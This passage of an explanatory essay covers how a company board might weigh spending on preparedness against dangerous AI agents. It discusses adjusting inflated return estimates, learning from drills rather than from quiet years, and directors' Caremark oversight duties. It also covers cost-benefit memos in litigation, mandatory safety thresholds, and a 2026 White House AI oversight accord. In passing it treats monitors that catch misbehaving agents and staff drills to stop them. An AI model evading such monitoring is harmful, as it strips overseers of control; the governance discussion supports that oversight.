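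Suppose ten proposals all have a true return of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 150 percentage points. The highest estimate of the ten will average about +231 per cent. A board that sees only one proposal can still be given an inflated estimate, because the safety team may have picked that proposal from ten.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the board would expect of such projects before seeing the figure. If both the prior and the errors follow bell curves,

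Adjusted return = prior average + *k* × (reported return − prior average),

where *k* = prior spread² ÷ (prior spread² + error²).

Suppose a programme has an estimated return of +200 per cent with an error of 150 points, and the board's prior centres on zero with a spread of 50 points. Then *k* = 2,500 ÷ (2,500 + 22,500) = 0.1, and the adjusted return is +20 per cent. A second programme, with an estimated return of only +60 per cent but an error of 50 points, has an adjusted return of +30 per cent, which makes it the better choice. Programmes that depend on a rare scenario usually have the noisiest estimates, so this adjustment affects them most.

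However, the adjusted return depends heavily on the prior. If the prior centred on +100 per cent, the first programme's adjusted return would be +110 per cent. A company can base its prior for ordinary projects on what past ones earned, but nobody has such a record for AI preparedness. Bell curves also fit these programmes' returns badly, because a return can't fall below −100 per cent and a few programmes may have enormous true returns. If some do, the formula would cut the highest estimates too far. The adjustment is a good reason to distrust a very high figure, but neither the original +200 per cent nor the adjusted +20 per cent is a measurement.

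### Judging the programme after quiet years

Five years without a company-threatening incident would be only weak evidence that the danger was never serious. The chance of such a period is 99.9 per cent if the scenario's weight is 0.1 per cent, and 98 per cent if it is 2 per cent. The likelihood ratio in favour of the lower weight is therefore 0.999 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02. A director who started at even odds between the two weights should then be 50.5 per cent confident in the lower one.

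An incident would have favoured the higher weight by a factor of 20. The board would then learn a great deal, but too late.

Records from other companies are more useful. If 100 comparable companies all had five years without such an incident, the evidence would favour the lower weight by a factor of 6.8, provided their risks were independent. That would raise the director's confidence in the lower weight from 50 to 87 per cent. Independence matters because companies that use the same AI model might all be safe or all be in danger.

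The safety team can't claim the quiet years as a success either, since they were likely with or without the programme. A better test is to look at things that happen often, such as drills. An earlier example assumed that staff act in time in half of the cases their monitors catch. If staff acted in time in only 4 of 20 unannounced drills, that assumption would look wrong, because a result that bad or worse would occur only 0.6 per cent of the time if the true rate were one half. The board can therefore learn more about the programme from twenty drills than from a decade without a disaster. It can also ask how many false alarms staff handled, how long they took to stop an agent and whether they fixed the faults from the last drill.

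When the five years end, renewing the programme is a new decision, because the risks over the next five years may be quite different.

### Directors' duties

Courts in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, rarely second-guess a budget. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors made an informed decision in good faith, and a bad result doesn't overturn that presumption. The $12 billion company's directors could normally fund the programme or decline it without liability, as long as they considered it properly and had no personal interest in the decision.

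Directors are more exposed to legal claims if they never look at the risk. In a Caremark claim, named after a 1996 case, shareholders accuse directors of failing to oversee the company. According to Beresford Booth's *What Is A Caremark Claim?* (2026), directors may be liable if they utterly failed to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. The shareholders must show bad faith, so these claims are very hard to win.

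*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the leading example of a claim that went forward. Three people died after eating contaminated Blue Bell ice cream, and the company recalled all its products. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold one kind of food. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no process for management to report on it, and no discussion of it in the minutes. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation* (2019) quotes the court as requiring directors, at a minimum, to "make a good faith effort — i.e., try" to monitor such risks. A court might well consider the safety of AI agents mission critical for a company that sells little else.

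Occasional reports from management may not be enough. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* describes a 2025 decision about a drug company whose managers could decide whether and when to tell the board about compliance problems. The court let the claim over the missing reporting system proceed, which is another reason to write down the events that management must report.

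Two Boeing cases show how much a board's records can matter. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, shareholders sued the directors, and in 2021 the court refused to dismiss the case. The defendants settled for $237.5 million and agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, and shareholders sued again.

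This time the judge, Zurn (2026), dismissed the claims in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. The directors had discussed safety at every board meeting, and the safety committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years. The shareholders argued that the many problems described in the board's reports were warnings it had ignored. Zurn replied that their argument would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. A report counts as a red flag only if it points clearly to lawbreaking or serious harm to the company and relates closely to what later went wrong.

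Zurn also separates business risk from legal risk. Courts leave business decisions to directors, such as how fast to build planes and how to manage the ordinary hazards of doing so. But directors can't knowingly make the company break the law to make a profit. The AI company's board can therefore use an expected return to choose between lawful safeguards, but not to decide whether to follow a safety law.

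The second Boeing case is encouraging for directors but a poor guide to safety. Among other problems, the reports showed that workers wrongly certified manufacturing steps as complete. Management had introduced new training and tools, but by 2023 it still saw no meaningful improvement. These measures were nevertheless enough to show good faith. A board could meet its legal duty with regular, detailed reports and still spend far too little on safety.

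How courts will apply these rules to AI is uncertain. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). A later lawsuit in a California federal court accuses the directors of Google's parent company of ignoring warnings about AI (Law360, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*). It concerns the use of creative works, images and voiceprints to train models, so even if it succeeds, it may not show much about how courts would treat claims about dangerous AI agents.

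### Could a written analysis be used against the company?

After an incident, a company document comparing a safeguard's cost with the harm it would prevent could look terrible in court. The best-known example is the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. In 1972 a Pinto caught fire in such a crash in California, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old passenger. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million. The appeal court upheld that amount in 1981 and condemned Ford for weighing lives and limbs against profits.

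The Ford memo that people often connect with the case was written in 1973 for the federal safety regulator, and covered fuel leaks when cars roll over, across all American cars and light trucks. Ford wasn't calculating what it would owe to Pinto victims. It calculated that a fix costing $11 a vehicle would cost $137 million in total and bring benefits of only $49.5 million, from avoiding 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each.

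The $200,000 value per life came from the regulator's figures. If Ford had used today's value of about $10 million, it would have reached the opposite result. Preventing the 180 deaths alone would be worth $1.8 billion, compared with a cost of roughly $1 billion in today's money.

But a higher value of life might not have impressed a jury. In experiments published in 2000, the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave nearly 500 jury-eligible adults short descriptions of cases in which a carmaker had decided against a safety improvement and people had died. They tended to punish the company more if it had done a cost-benefit analysis first. Their awards were also larger when the company had used a higher value of life in its analysis, even though a higher value should make a company more careful.

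These results are a reasonable warning, but the participants read summaries and decided alone, whereas a real jury hears both sides and deliberates. In every case, the company had declined the improvement, so the experiments don't show that a jury would punish a company for an analysis that led it to buy the safeguard.

For the $12 billion company, the extra legal risk is probably small. Suppose the board paper would add $50 million in punitive damages after one in five major incidents. The expected cost is 0.045 × 0.2 × $50 million = $450,000. In a company-threatening incident, a larger award would mostly come out of assets shareholders had already lost. The analysis would be worth more than $450,000 if it led the board to notice that the second stage loses $700,000 at the current weights.

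Keeping no written record also carries a legal risk. The lack of any discussion of food safety in Blue Bell's minutes hurt its directors, while Boeing's records helped its directors in 2026. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to record how they deal with reported risks as events happen. Even if the board said nothing, engineers could still discuss costs in emails, which a court could order the company to hand over.

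The paper's contents matter more than its existence. If its table counted only the company's own losses, a court would see that the directors had ignored most of the harm to the public. Showing the social return beside the private one would be better, but it would make a refusal harder to defend. A board that saw an estimate of 469 per cent and declined the programme would need a good reason, such as a cheaper way to get the same protection, and should record it.

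### Safeguards required whatever their return

Some people think a company should not calculate the return on certain safeguards. A laboratory's safety framework may require stronger protections once a model reaches a capability threshold, as OpenAI's did for Astra. Similarly, a company must meet a legal minimum standard even if breaking the law would be cheaper.

The moral argument for such rules is that the people an AI disaster would hurt have not agreed to the risk and may get nothing from the product, so a profit for shareholders does not justify exposing them to it. The practical argument is that a published threshold is harder to change than an estimate. A manager who wants to launch next week can turn the return on preparedness from positive to negative by lowering the weight on a disaster from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent.

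The main reply is that anyone who sets a threshold is already weighing costs against harm. Suppose a rule requires $5 million of extra safeguards for any model that passes a certain hacking test, and the safeguards would remove 20 per cent of a $100 billion loss to society. The rule pays for itself if such a model has more than a 1 in 4,000 chance of causing the loss. A rule-maker who sets the threshold higher is either assuming that the models just below it are less likely than that to cause the loss, or caring less about the harm than about the cost.

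This reply shows that thresholds depend on estimates, but thresholds can still be useful. A company can weigh the costs when it writes the rule, with no launch waiting, and then refuse to reopen the question for each model. The greater weakness is that a company can rewrite its rule when following it becomes expensive. Anthropic has already dropped its commitment to pause, partly because its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. A legal standard is harder for one company to change, but a regulator would have the same trouble with the tests.

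A board can use both approaches by treating required safeguards as fixed and calculating the return only on the spending it is free to choose. Suppose the law required $6 million of the company's $20 million programme, and that part avoided $9 million in expected losses. The other $14 million would avoid $14.8 million in expected losses, a return of 6 per cent, and the board should base its vote on that return. The analyst should still compare the costs of different ways to meet the legal requirement.

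### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of oversight, which Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* lists as controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

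The board committee's job is to oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems they find, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they will aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by that date.

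The accord is voluntary. Mondaq points out that it has no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge and doesn't specify what the auditors must test. It also sets no minimum budget and doesn't require boards to estimate a return, so a committee could meet every month, read every report and still approve too little money.

Even so, the arrangement could improve a board's estimate. An outside evaluator who tests the monitors can give directors an effectiveness figure that the safety team didn't choose. The committee could also decide whether a trigger for more funding has been met, instead of leaving that decision to the managers whose budgets depend on it. The $12 billion company hasn't signed the accord, but it could set up the same kind of committee at little cost. The benefit will depend on what the evaluator may test, because confirming that the monitors are running doesn't show whether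 they would catch a real attack.
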